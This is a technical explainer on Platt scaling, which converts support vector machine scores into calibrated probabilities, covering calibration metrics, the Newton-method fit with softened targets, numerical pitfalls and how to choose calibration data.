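# Platt scaling for support vector machines, and how miscalibrated probabilities hurt ensembles

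## What a support vector machine outputs and what calibration means

A support vector machine (SVM) is a machine-learning method that learns from labelled examples to sort cases into two classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. For each new case x, it computes a signed number f(x), called the score, whose sign gives the predicted class. The score can be −3 or 7.2, so it is not a probability, and training does not tie a score of 1 to any particular chance that the case is positive. Platt scaling, introduced by Platt (1999), fits a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) after training to convert each score into an estimated probability between 0 and 1. People use these probabilities to weigh costs, report risks and build ensembles, which combine several classifiers (the members) into one forecast. A member with poor probabilities can make the ensemble perform worse than its best member.

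### The score and the hinge loss

Write the label y as +1 for a positive case and −1 for a negative one. The product y·f(x) is the margin. It is positive when the sign of the score is right, and it grows as the score moves further to the correct side of zero. SVM training looks for the function f with the smallest average hinge loss,

$$[1 - y f(x)]_+ = \max(0,\ 1 - y f(x)),$$

plus a penalty on complicated functions. A margin of 1 or more costs nothing, a margin of 0.4 costs 0.6, and a margin of −2 costs 3. The obvious alternative would be to count errors directly, but the error count jumps at zero and is hard to minimise. Lin (2001), in *A Note on Margin-based Loss Functions in Classification*, proves that the hinge loss is the tightest convex upper bound on it.

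To see why this training does not yield probabilities, let p be the true probability that a case with features x is positive, and ask which score has the lowest expected hinge loss. For scores between −1 and 1 the expected loss is

$$p(1-f) + (1-p)(1+f) = 1 - (2p-1)f.$$

This is a straight line in f, so the minimum is at +1 if p is above one half and at −1 if p is below it. Scores beyond those ends only increase the expected loss. The best score is therefore the sign of 2p − 1. A best score of +1 shows only that p exceeds one half, since it is the same for p = 0.51 and p = 0.99. Lin notes that the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y·f)), which logistic regression uses, has its minimum at the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), and that the squared loss (1 − y·f)² has its minimum at 2p − 1. Either of these values determines p.

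*Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2007) examines what an SVM can estimate with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible f. The hinge-loss score cannot recover p on any interval, while an SVM trained on the squared hinge loss can recover it over the whole range but loses sparseness. An SVM's score depends only on some of the training cases, the support vectors, and having fewer of them makes prediction faster. If every case has a 90% chance of belonging to its more likely class, the share of training cases that become support vectors tends to 20% under the hinge loss and 100% under the squared hinge loss. Intermediate losses offer a compromise. A mixture of one third squared hinge and two thirds hinge allows estimates of p only between 1/4 and 3/4, and gives up sparseness in exactly that range. Platt had already identified non-sparse solutions as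 the drawback of training a kernel classifier by maximum likelihood, and instead fitted the sigmoid after training the SVM.

The step from −1 to +1 is a limiting result. A real SVM, with finite data and a penalty on f, produces scores of many sizes, and these can carry a good deal of information. *Using SVM to Estimate and Predict Binary Choice Models* (Chang, Park and Yan, 2026) studies the case where the true probability depends on a weighted sum of the features. Under a linearity condition on those features, the slope of the SVM's separating hyperplane consistently estimates the weights, as logistic regression does, provided the classes are reweighted when they are severely unbalanced. In that setting the SVM can put cases in the right order, but it lacks the scale needed to turn that order into probabilities.

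Reading the hinge loss as a likelihood does not turn a support vector machine's scores into valid probabilities. This approach takes the probability of a label to be a constant times the exponential of minus the weighted loss. *Probabilistic Methods for Support Vector Machines* points out that the values for the two labels then add up to 1 only where the score is exactly 1 or −1. With a weight of 1 on the loss, they add up to about 0.65 at the decision boundary.

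The other shortcut is to stretch the scores onto [0,1] with (f − min)/(max − min). Each result then depends on the lowest and highest scores in the data. If scores run from −3 to 3, a score of 1 becomes 0.67. Add a single case with a score of 9 and the score of 1 becomes 0.33, so a case that the SVM classifies as positive now has a "probability" below one half. Even without outliers, the map is linear, so it preserves the relative spacing of the scores, which is what needed correcting. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, rescaled SVM scores this way and found that they were still concentrated in the middle of the range. The observed fraction of positives, plotted against the rescaled scores, followed an S-shaped curve instead of the straight line that calibrated probabilities would give.

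### Calibration and ranking

A classifier is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability p, a fraction p turn out positive. Formally, P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s for every forecast s, where S is the forecast and Y is the outcome, now written as 1 or 0. Calibration is a property of groups of cases, so one dry day does not refute an 80% forecast of rain. If it rains on only half the days in a long run of 80% forecasts, the forecasts are miscalibrated.

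Ranking is separate from calibration and is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a random positive is scored above a random negative, with ties counting one half. For example, suppose ten cases fall into two groups of five, with one positive in the low group and four in the high group. A model that gives 0.2 to every case in the low group and 0.8 to every case in the high group is calibrated, while one that gives 0.4 and 0.6 is underconfident. Both models order 16 of the 25 positive-negative pairs correctly, tie on 8 and get 1 wrong, so both have an AUC of (16 + 4)/25 = 0.8. More generally, *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves that a non-decreasing transformation of the forecasts leaves the AUC unchanged, apart from the effect of any ties it creates.

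The difference matters when someone acts on the predicted probabilities. If a miss has a loss of 1 and a false alarm has a loss of 3, the rule that minimizes expected loss is to act when the probability is at least 3/(3+1) = 0.75. Under this rule, someone using the calibrated model acts on the high group and has one false alarm and one miss, for a total loss of 4. Someone using the underconfident model never acts and misses all five positives, for a total loss of 5.

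### Measuring the quality of probabilities

A reliability diagram shows calibration by grouping forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plotting the fraction of positives in each bin against the bin's mean forecast. Calibrated forecasts fall near the diagonal. *Classifier calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2023) draws a reliability diagram from 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. It rained after 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20% and 29%, or 23%, so those forecasts were about right. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, and after 6 of the 7 between 70% and 79%, or 86%. These higher forecasts were roughly ten points too low, though a bin of only seven forecasts is weak evidence.

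The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number, the average gap between forecast and observed frequency, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with 30 cases in five bins. The bins hold 11, 7, 3, 7 and 2 cases and have gaps of 0.08, 0.08, 0.24, 0.48 and 0.05, so the ECE is 5.62/30 = 0.187, with 60% of it coming from the fourth bin. The ECE also depends on how the cases are binned. The underconfident model above has an ECE of 0.2 with a bin for each group, but an ECE of zero with all ten cases in one bin, because the mean forecast and the fraction of positives are then both 0.5. Many papers also report a variant that compares the probability of the predicted class with accuracy, and the two versions can differ even when there are only two classes.

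The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome. For the calibrated model, four cases in each group miss by 0.2 and one misses by 0.8, which gives (4 × 0.04 + 0.64)/5 = 0.16. For the underconfident model the same sum gives (4 × 0.16 + 0.36)/5 = 0.20. (Brier's original version adds up the squared differences for both classes and so comes out twice as large, which is worth checking before comparing numbers across papers.)

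Log loss is the mean negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. The calibrated model gives 0.8 to the true class in four cases out of five and 0.2 in the fifth, so its log loss is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.500. If a model gives the true class a probability of zero in even one case, its log loss is infinite. Both the Brier score and log loss are strictly proper, which means that the true probabilities score better on average than any other forecast.

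Here are the two models again, with an overconfident model that ranks the cases the same way and a constant forecast of the base rate (the overall fraction of positives).

| Model | Low / high group | AUC | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| Underconfident | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.592 |
| Overconfident | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.196 | 0.929 |
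| Constant | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

The underconfident and overconfident models have nearly the same ECE and Brier score. Their log losses differ sharply because the overconfident model gives the true class a probability of only 0.01 in two of the ten cases. Its log loss is worse than the constant's.

### Splitting the Brier score

A Brier score mixes two things, and one can separate them. Let C be the true fraction of positives among the cases that receive forecast S. Then

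$$E[(S-Y)^2] = E[(S-C)^2] + E[C(1-C)].$$

The first term is the calibration loss, which is zero for a calibrated model. The second is the refinement loss, which is small when the forecasts separate the cases into groups that are almost all positive or almost all negative. In the example, the underconfident model's loss of 0.20 is the sum of a calibration loss of (0.6 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and a refinement loss of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The calibrated model has the same refinement loss and no calibration loss, so its total is 0.16. Log loss splits in the same way but uses a different measure of distance in the first term.

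Charpentier and Fernandes Machado further divide the refinement loss into information that was in the features but is missing from the forecast, and uncertainty that the features themselves leave open. In their illustration, half the cases have a true probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1, and the forecast is 0.5 for all of them. This forecast is perfectly calibrated, yet 0.16 of its Brier score of 0.25 is lost information, and the other 0.09 is unavoidable uncertainty. Like any calibration method, Platt scaling maps old forecasts to new ones, so it can remove the calibration loss but cannot recover distinctions that the old forecasts never contained.

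### Why a low ECE is not enough

The constant forecast in the table has a perfect ECE but doesn't distinguish positive cases from negative ones. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, gives the same warning about classifiers that ignore their inputs. In a finite sample, a constant forecast can even have a lower ECE than the true probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example where the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. The ECE of a constant 0.5 forecast shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Forecasting every true probability exactly gives an ECE of at least 1/3 if each distinct forecast has its own bin, since each bin then holds one case and its observed frequency is 0 or 1. Wider bins reduce the effect but don't reverse it. Replacing all forecasts with their average never raises the ECE on any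 sample, because positive and negative gaps between forecasts and observed frequencies cancel.

Hartline and colleagues construct a measure that removes the incentive to misreport. It splits the forecasts at a random threshold, squares the summed error on each side and averages over thresholds. But it measures only calibration, and a constant forecast of the base rate is calibrated, so it too must be used alongside a measure that rewards separating the cases.

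ECE can rank methods differently from the Brier score and log loss. *RCProb* (2026) compares methods that turn ensembles of decision trees into readable rules. The method with the lowest ECE, DFT, had much worse Brier scores and log loss than the others. Its average stated probability was 0.723 and its accuracy was 0.717, so its probabilities matched its accuracy mainly because they were low. The paper's own method had an average stated probability of 0.910 and an accuracy of 0.861, a wider gap but with much better predictions. The paper's statistical tests did not establish that the methods differed in ECE, which is another reason to report the Brier score or log loss alongside it.

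### Averaging and stacking

Averaging uses the mean of the members' probabilities for a case, with equal or unequal weights, as the ensemble's probability. With equal weights, the average of 0.6 and 0.9 from two members is 0.75.

Stacking trains a second-level model, often a logistic regression, to predict the label from the members' outputs. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, for instance, fitted such a model to the outputs of a logistic regression and a random forest on cases that neither had seen in training.

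## Fitting the sigmoid to SVM scores

Platt scaling takes the scores of a set of labelled cases, preferably ones that played no part in training the SVM, and fits the curve

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp(Af+B)}$$

to their labels by choosing two numbers, A and B. After that, anyone who wants a probability for a new case computes its score f and puts it into the formula.

### Earlier ways to get a probability

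An SVM is a kernel classifier. Its score for a new case is a constant plus a weighted sum of the case's similarities to the training cases, as measured by a kernel function. Platt proposed the sigmoid in the chapter *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, which also reviews several earlier ways of getting probabilities from kernel classifiers.

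The statistician Grace Wahba's approach trains the kernel classifier by maximum likelihood instead of with the hinge loss, and penalizes complicated functions. This gives probabilities directly but, as Platt objected, loses sparseness. Zhu and Hastie (2005), in *Kernel Logistic Regression*, find that the logistic and hinge losses are similar in shape, with both growing linearly as the margin becomes very negative. But the logistic loss never reaches zero, so in general every training case keeps some weight.

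Vladimir Vapnik's method keeps the SVM and models the probability as a function of both the score and the case's position along the separating hyperplane, using a sum of cosine terms. It gave strong results, but it requires solving a system of linear equations for every new case. Platt's sigmoid avoids this step by using the score alone. As a result, two cases with the same score always get the same probability, even if one lies in a region where the SVM makes more mistakes.

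Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani fitted a normal distribution to the scores of each class, with the same variance for both, and applied Bayes' rule. This also gives a sigmoid, but the shared variance fixes its slope, and they set its position so that a score of 0 gets a probability of one half. That leaves little room to fit the data. A more flexible version gives each class its own variance. The log-odds are then a quadratic function of the score, so the probability can fall as the score rises. Suppose the classes are equally common, the positives' scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the negatives' scores have mean −1 and standard deviation 1. A score of 2 then gets a probability of 0.96, but a score of 4 gets 0.008, because the negatives' wider distribution has the higher density at extreme scores in both directions.

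Platt fitted the probability directly as a sigmoid function of the SVM score, without first modelling the distribution of scores in each class. Histograms of real SVM scores looked far from normal and closer to exponential within each class, and applying Bayes' rule to two exponentials gives a sigmoid.

### What A and B do

Taking log-odds on both sides of the formula gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -Af - B,$$

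so Platt scaling assumes that the log-odds are a straight-line function of the score. A is the slope and is normally negative, since higher scores should mean higher probabilities. With A = −1.2, each extra unit of score multiplies the odds by exp(1.2), or about 3.3. With A = −5 it multiplies them by about 148, and the curve is close to a step. A positive A would mean that higher scores went with fewer positives in the data used for the fit, which is a reason to look for swapped labels or a useless classifier before using the probabilities.

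B shifts the curve sideways. The probability is one half where Af + B = 0, that is, at a score of −B/A. If A is negative, a positive B moves this point to the right of zero, and cases with slightly positive scores get probabilities below one half. The SVM's own rule, which predicts positive when f is above 0, and the rule "predict positive when p is above 0.5" then disagree about those cases. More generally, the probability reaches a chosen threshold c at the score

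$$f = \frac{\log\frac{c}{1-c} + B}{-A}.$$

Any negative A keeps the cases in the same order, so the AUC does not change.

Silva Filho and colleagues describe Platt scaling as logistic regression with a single input, the score. Logistic regression software usually writes the model as p = 1/(1 + exp(−(wf + b))), so w = −A and b = −B. Copying parameters between the two conventions without changing the signs gives 1 − p instead of p.

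### Comparisons with kernel logistic regression

Platt tested the method on three data sets. According to Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, the main one was Adult, a set of census records. Platt compared an SVM with a sigmoid to a kernel classifier trained by penalised maximum likelihood, on both error rate and likelihood. Neither was better overall. The SVM with a sigmoid produced probabilities of similar quality and stayed sparse. Adding the sigmoid also often improved the SVM's classifications, which it can only do by moving the threshold. In Platt's experiments, the fitted curve crossed a probability of one half at a score of −0.17 instead of 0.

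Rüping's *A Simple Method For Estimating Conditional Probabilities For SVMs* made a larger comparison, between SVMs with Platt's sigmoid and kernel logistic regression, a kernel classifier trained by penalised maximum likelihood. It used 11 data sets and ten-fold cross-validation. With a linear kernel, the mean squared error of the probabilities averaged 0.0912 for the SVM with Platt's sigmoid and 0.1000 for kernel logistic regression. With a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which treats cases as similar when they lie close together, the averages were 0.0770 and 0.0748 respectively.

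These averages mix easy data sets with hard ones, so Rüping also ranked nine methods on each data set and ran significance tests. With the linear kernel, the two methods had the same average rank for squared error, 3.18. Kernel logistic regression was significantly better in cross-entropy (equivalent to log loss) on four data sets and significantly worse on two. With the RBF kernel, it was significantly better on six and significantly worse on none, and its average rank for squared error was 1.82 against 2.82. "Comparable quality" is therefore a fair description for linear kernels. With RBF kernels, kernel logistic regression had a consistent advantage, though only about 3% in average squared error. Rüping chose the settings of both methods to maximise accuracy, and choosing them for good probabilities might have changed the gap.

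The case for the sigmoid rested as much on the sparseness of SVMs as on the quality of the probabilities, but the sparseness argument is now weaker. *Binary Kernel Logistic Regression* (2025) presents a form of kernel logistic regression that encourages sparse solutions and whose training algorithm converges. On 12 data sets, its trade-off between accuracy and sparseness was competitive with an SVM's, and it produces probabilities without a separate fit. Platt scaling is still simpler for anyone who already has a trained SVM.

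### Why the targets are not 0 and 1

The obvious way to fit the curve is to give every positive case a target of 1 and every negative case a target of 0. Platt moved both targets inwards. If the data for the fit contain N+ positives and N− negatives, the targets are

$$t_+ = \frac{N_+ + 1}{N_+ + 2}, \qquad t_- = \frac{1}{N_- + 2}.$$

They come from a small Bayesian calculation. Let q be the unknown probability that a case like the observed positives is positive, and suppose that before seeing any data every value of q between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After N+ cases that all turned out positive, the density of q is proportional to q to the power N+, and its mean is

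$$\frac{\int_0^1 q^{N_+ +1}\,dq}{\int_0^1 q^{N_+}\,dq} = \frac{1/(N_+ + 2)}{1/(N_+ + 1)} = \frac{N_+ + 1}{N_+ + 2}.$$

Laplace's rule of succession gives the positives a probability of (N+ + 1)/(N+ + 2) of being positive, where N+ and N− are the numbers of positive and negative examples. The same rule gives the negatives a probability of (N− + 1)/(N− + 2) of being negative, which leaves 1/(N− + 2) for being positive. *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) also traces these targets to Bayes' rule with a uniform prior over the labels of out-of-sample data. The calculation is crude because it ignores the examples' scores, so a positive far on the wrong side of the boundary gets the same target as one far on the right side.

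Suppose that four positives all have a score of 1 and six negatives all have a score of −1. With targets of 1 and 0, there is no best curve, because a steeper one always fits better. With B at 0, for example, changing A from −5 to −10 raises the positives' probability from 0.993 to 0.99995. The same happens whenever all the positives score above all the negatives, which is common with few cases or an easy problem. With the softened targets, 5/6 and 1/8, the best curve has A = −1.78 and B = 0.17 and passes exactly through both targets. *Matching Catalogues by Probabilistic Pattern Classification* describes the purpose of the non-binary targets as avoiding a very rapid change in the probability from zero to one.

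Vovk and colleagues treat the targets as a form of regularisation and point out that Platt's method never has an infinite log loss. The loss stays finite because, with finite A and B, the curve approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them. The targets do not cap the output, so an extreme score in new data can still produce a very confident forecast. On the curve just fitted, a score of 3 gets a probability of 0.994, well above the target of 5/6.

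The softened targets approach 0 and 1 as the number of examples in each class grows. *Balancing Predictive Relevance of Ligand Biochemical Activities* (Pecha, 2021) fitted sigmoids to SVMs that predict whether a molecule is active against a biological target. One calibration set had 92 active molecules and 108 inactive ones, which gives targets of 93/94 ≈ 0.989 for the active class and 1/110 ≈ 0.009 for the inactive class. When the classes are unbalanced, the rarer class gets a target further from 0 or 1. For example, 10 positives and 990 negatives give targets of 0.917 and 0.001, respectively.

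One might worry that this pulls the forecasts for a rare class away from its true frequency. It hardly does. At the best fit, as the derivatives below show, the fitted probabilities add up to the same total as the targets, and that total is

$$N_+ - \frac{N_+}{N_+ + 2} + \frac{N_-}{N_- + 2}.$$

Both fractions lie between 0 and 1, so the total is within one case of the actual number of positives. The softened targets make the curve less steep but barely change its average.

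### Finding A and B

Write z for Af + B. The fit minimises the cross-entropy between the targets and the fitted probabilities,

$$F(A,B) = -\sum_i \big[t_i \log p_i + (1-t_i)\log(1-p_i)\big].$$

With targets of 0 and 1, dividing F by the number of cases would give the log loss. The derivatives are simple because the derivative of each term with respect to z is t − p:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial A} = \sum_i f_i(t_i-p_i), \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial B} = \sum_i (t_i - p_i).$$

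At the minimum, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the sigmoid's parameters A and B are both zero. The zero derivative for B means that the probabilities and the targets have the same sum. Given that, the zero derivative for A means that the remaining differences between targets and probabilities are uncorrelated with the SVM scores.

No formula gives the solution directly, so a computer has to approach it in steps. Lin, Lin and Weng (2007), in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, use Newton's method, which needs the matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian:

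$$H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\begin{bmatrix} f_i^2 & f_i \\ f_i & 1\end{bmatrix}.$$

They prove that F is convex, so any minimum the algorithm finds is the global one. In any direction (a, b) in the plane of the two parameters, the curvature of F is the sum of p(1 − p)(af + b)² over the cases, which cannot be negative. It is zero only if af + b is zero for every case, which requires all the scores to be equal.

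Each iteration of Newton's method replaces F with a quadratic function that has the same slope and curvature at the current point, and moves towards the minimum of that function. The step δ solves

$$(H + \sigma I)\,\delta = -\nabla F,$$

where ∇F is the vector of the two first derivatives, I is the identity matrix and σ is a tiny number, 10⁻¹², that keeps the equations solvable when H is nearly singular. Since there are only two unknowns, a program can write out the solution explicitly.

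Far from the minimum, the quadratic may approximate F poorly, and the full step may overshoot. The algorithm therefore backtracks, trying the full step, then half of it, then a quarter, and so on, until F falls by at least 0.0001 times the drop predicted from the slope alone. The iterations stop when both derivatives are smaller than 0.00001.

The starting point is A = 0 and B = log((N− + 1)/(N+ + 1)), which gives every case the same probability, (N+ + 1)/(N+ + N− + 2), close to the fraction of positives. (Pecha prints the ratio the other way up, which starts from the fraction of negatives. Because F is convex, a sound algorithm still reaches the same answer.)

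The proof that the algorithm converges uses the softened targets. Since every target is strictly between 0 and 1, the loss on each case grows without limit as its z goes to plus or minus infinity. The search therefore cannot go to infinity while F keeps falling, as it could in the separated example with targets of 0 and 1. The method converges even if all the scores are equal. A and B are then not unique, but every solution gives all cases the same probability, the mean of the targets.

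Platt's original algorithm was a version of the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which was designed for least-squares problems. It adds a number, λ, to the diagonal of the Hessian matrix. When λ is large, the step is short and points almost straight downhill. When λ is small, the step is close to Newton's. The algorithm divides λ by ten after a step that lowers F and multiplies it by ten after a step that fails. Lin and colleagues note that this rule does not guarantee convergence to the minimum, and that the known convergence proofs need more careful rules. They also considered trust-region methods, which limit the length of each step directly. They accepted that these may be more robust but judged them too complicated for a problem with two variables. Pecha used Newton's method with a trust region. Because F is convex, Pecha's method and Lin's should arrive at the same curve.

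### A fit to ten scores

Suppose four positives have scores of 1.6, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.3, and six negatives have scores of 0.5, −0.2, −0.7, −1.0, −1.3 and −1.8. The classes overlap because the negative at 0.5 scores above two positives and the negative at −0.2 scores above one. The targets are 5/6 for the positives and 1/8 for the negatives.

The start is A = 0 and B = log(7/5) = 0.336, so every case has a probability of 5/12, or 0.417. A positive then has a gap t − p of 0.417 and a negative has a gap of −0.292. The positives' scores add up to 2.6 and the negatives' to −4.5, so the derivatives are

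$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial A} = 2.6(0.417) + (-4.5)(-0.292) = 2.396,$$

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial B} = 4(0.417) + 6(-0.292) = -0.083.$$

The derivative for A is large and positive, so A has to fall, which turns the flat line into a rising curve. The derivative for B is small because the starting probability is already close to the mean target.

For the Hessian, p(1 − p) is 0.243 for every case, the squared scores add up to 10.33 and the scores themselves to −1.9. Multiplying gives

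$$H = \begin{bmatrix} 2.511 & -0.462 \\ -0.462 & 2.431\end{bmatrix}.$$

Solving the two equations gives a step of −0.982 in A and −0.152 in B, so the new values are A = −0.982 and B = 0.184. F falls from 6.76 to 5.52, and the algorithm accepts the full step. The second step gives A = −1.18 and B = 0.24. After the third, the values have settled at about A = −1.20 and B = 0.25, with F at 5.48.

The table shows the intermediate probabilities. Its last column comes from fitting the same sigmoid to targets of 1 and 0, which gives A = −2.39 and B = 0.31.

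| Score | Label | Target | p after one step | Final p | Final p with 0/1 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | positive | 0.833 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | positive | 0.833 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | negative | 0.125 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | positive | 0.833 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| −0.2 | negative | 0.125 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| −0.3 | positive | 0.833 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| −0.7 | negative | 0.125 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
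| −1.0 | negative | 0.125 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| −1.3 | negative | 0.125 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| −1.8 | negative | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

With only ten cases, the softened targets halve the slope. The highest score gets 0.84 instead of 0.97, and the lowest gets 0.08 instead of 0.01. Ten cases are too few to show which curve is more accurate, but only two of them have scores above 0.5, which is weak evidence for a probability of 0.97. The final probabilities add up to 4.08, compared with four actual positives.

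The fitted probability is 0.5 at a score of 0.25/1.20, or about 0.21. The SVM labels a new case with a score of 0.1 positive, but its fitted probability is only 0.47. None of the ten cases scores between 0 and 0.21, so moving the threshold from 0 to 0.21 changes none of their predicted labels. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, as assumed earlier, the probability threshold rises to 0.75. This corresponds to a score of (log 3 + 0.25)/1.20, or about 1.12, and only the case at 1.6 reaches it.

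### Errors in code and in arithmetic

Lin and colleagues found a mistake in the pseudocode in Platt's chapter. The loop that computes F for a new pair of parameters uses a variable t for the target but never updates it from case to case. Because t still holds the target of the last case from an earlier loop, the program compares all the probabilities with that one target.

In the ten-score example, if the last case is a negative, the program uses 1/8 as the target for all ten cases. F then appears to rise from 5.81 to 6.80 on the first Newton step, when it actually falls from 6.76 to 5.52. A rule that accepts only steps that lower F would wrongly reject this step.

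Other problems come from the limited precision of computer arithmetic. If z is large, exp(z) exceeds the largest number the machine can store and overflows. If p is very close to 1, computing 1 − p subtracts two nearly equal numbers and loses most or all of the correct digits (catastrophic cancellation). Lin and colleagues give the example of a score of 1 with A = −64 and B = 0. The true value of 1 − p is about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸, but the subtraction gives zero in double precision. The program must then compute log(0), which Platt's pseudocode sets to −200.

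Rearranging the formula avoids the subtraction. The contribution of one case to F is

$$-\big[t\log p + (1-t)\log(1-p)\big] = (t-1)z + \log(1+e^{z}) = tz + \log(1+e^{-z}).$$

The three expressions are mathematically equal, but the last two never compute 1 − p or take the logarithm of zero. The program uses the last one when z is at least 0 and the middle one when z is negative, so the exponent is never positive and the exponential cannot overflow. At worst it underflows to zero, which does little harm.

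The same switch works for the probabilities. When z is at least 0, the program computes p as exp(−z)/(1 + exp(−z)) and 1 − p as 1/(1 + exp(−z)). When z is negative, it computes p as 1/(1 + exp(z)) and 1 − p as exp(z)/(1 + exp(z)). Many languages also have a log1p function, which computes log(1 + x) accurately when x is tiny. These changes also matter after the fit, because converting new scores into probabilities uses the same formula.

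To measure the effect, Lin and colleagues corrected the mistake in Platt's pseudocode and compared the corrected version with their own on two public data sets, sonar and shuttle. They trained SVMs with RBF kernels, using 11 values of the penalty on errors and 10 values of the kernel's width parameter, which gave 110 sigmoid fits per data set. They tried both keeping σ at 10⁻¹² throughout and setting it to zero whenever H was safely invertible. The averages per fit were as follows.

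| Data set | Algorithm | Overflow errors | Iterations | Final F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | Platt's, corrected | 0 | 5.77 | 107.78 |
| Sonar | Newton, fixed σ | 0 | 5.56 | 107.78 |
| Sonar | Newton, varying σ | 0 | 5.56 | 107.78 |
| Shuttle | Platt's, corrected | 589.30 | 8.00 | 158.62 |
| Shuttle | Newton, fixed σ | 0 | 6.66 | 157.83 |
| Shuttle | Newton, varying σ | 0 | 6.68 | 157.83 |

The choice of algorithm made almost no difference on sonar. On shuttle, the older version overflowed hundreds of times per fit and ended with an F about 0.5% higher on average. That small gap could come from a few bad fits among many good ones, and Lin and colleagues report that Platt's algorithm sometimes failed to return a decent solution. Newton's method rarely needed backtracking. It never backtracked on sonar, and on shuttle it did so 0.17 times per iteration with a fixed σ and 0.24 times with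 a varying one. Lin and colleagues recommend the fixed σ, which is also simpler to program.

The test covered only two data sets, but the main reasons to prefer the newer algorithm are its convergence proof and safer arithmetic, which do not depend on the data. Lin and colleagues added the algorithm to LIBSVM, a widely used SVM library, in version 2.6. New software still uses Platt scaling. For example, *TorchKM* (2026), a library that trains kernel classifiers on graphics processors, uses it to turn SVM scores into probabilities.

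## Choosing the data for the fit, and what the software does

Fitting A and B requires a set of scores with known labels. The SVM's training cases could supply these, but training has already shaped their scores, so a sigmoid fitted to them is usually too steep.

### Why training scores mislead

Training pulls cases up to a margin of 1, where the hinge loss falls to zero and moving them further can't reduce it. Some support vectors stay inside the margin or on the wrong side of zero, and the rest score exactly +1 or −1. *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods* advises against fitting the sigmoid to these scores because new cases are unlikely to get those two values. Wu, Lin and Weng (2004), in *Probability Estimates for Multi-class Classification by Pairwise Coupling*, also warn that scores easily cluster at ±1 and use cross-validated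 scores instead.

The problem is worst when the SVM separates the training data completely, which a flexible kernel often makes possible. Suppose 100 positives all score 1 and 100 negatives all score −1. The softened targets are 101/102 and 1/102, and the best curve has A = −4.6 and B = 0. It gives a probability of 0.99 at a score of 1 and 0.91 at a score of 0.5. If only 80% of new cases with a score of 1 are positive, the log loss on those cases is 0.93, compared with 0.50 for a forecast of 0.8. Softening the targets helps less as the training set grows. With 1,000 cases per class and everything else unchanged, A is −6.9 and the log loss is 1.38.

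### Scores for cases the SVM has not seen

The simplest remedy is to hold out a calibration set. Platt suggested training the SVM on 70% of the labelled cases and fitting the sigmoid to its scores on the other 30%. This requires training only one SVM, but neither the SVM nor the sigmoid uses all the labelled cases.

Cross-validation makes better use of the data. Platt proposed three folds and noted that more would work too. With five, one trains an SVM on four folds, scores the cases in the fifth, and repeats until every case has an out-of-fold score. One can then pool the scores, fit a single sigmoid to them, and train a final SVM on all the cases. Or one can keep the five SVMs, fit a sigmoid to each SVM's scores on its left-out fold, and average the five probabilities for each new case.

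The table compares the computation required for 1,000 labelled cases, assuming that training time grows with the square of the number of cases. This is optimistic for kernel SVMs, since *SVC*, the documentation for the SVM classifier in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, describes the growth as at least quadratic.

| Design | SVMs trained | Cases per SVM | Cases per sigmoid | Training time (one full SVM = 1) | SVMs run per new case |
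|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out 30% | 1 | 700 | 300 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Five folds, pooled scores | 6 | 800, then 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.2 | 1 |
| Five folds, one sigmoid each | 5 | 800 | 200 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Leave-one-out, pooled scores | 1,001 | 999, then 1,000 | 1,000 | about 1,000 | 1 |

In the pooled design, the sigmoid is fitted to the scores of SVMs trained on 800 cases but converts the scores of a final SVM trained on 1,000. If the final SVM separates the classes better, its probabilities will not be quite extreme enough.

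The scale of the scores can also change. LIBSVM and scikit-learn set the penalty on errors with a parameter C. *TorchKM* relates C to λ, the weight on the penalty for complicated functions relative to the average hinge loss, by λ = 1/(2nC), where n is the number of training cases. If C stays fixed while n rises from 800 to 1,000, λ falls by 20%, so the final SVM can produce larger scores. Suppose A = −2 and B = 0, and the final SVM scores a case 1.2 when the earlier SVMs would have scored it 1. The probability rises from 0.88 to 0.92, which is right only if the final SVM is correspondingly more accurate.

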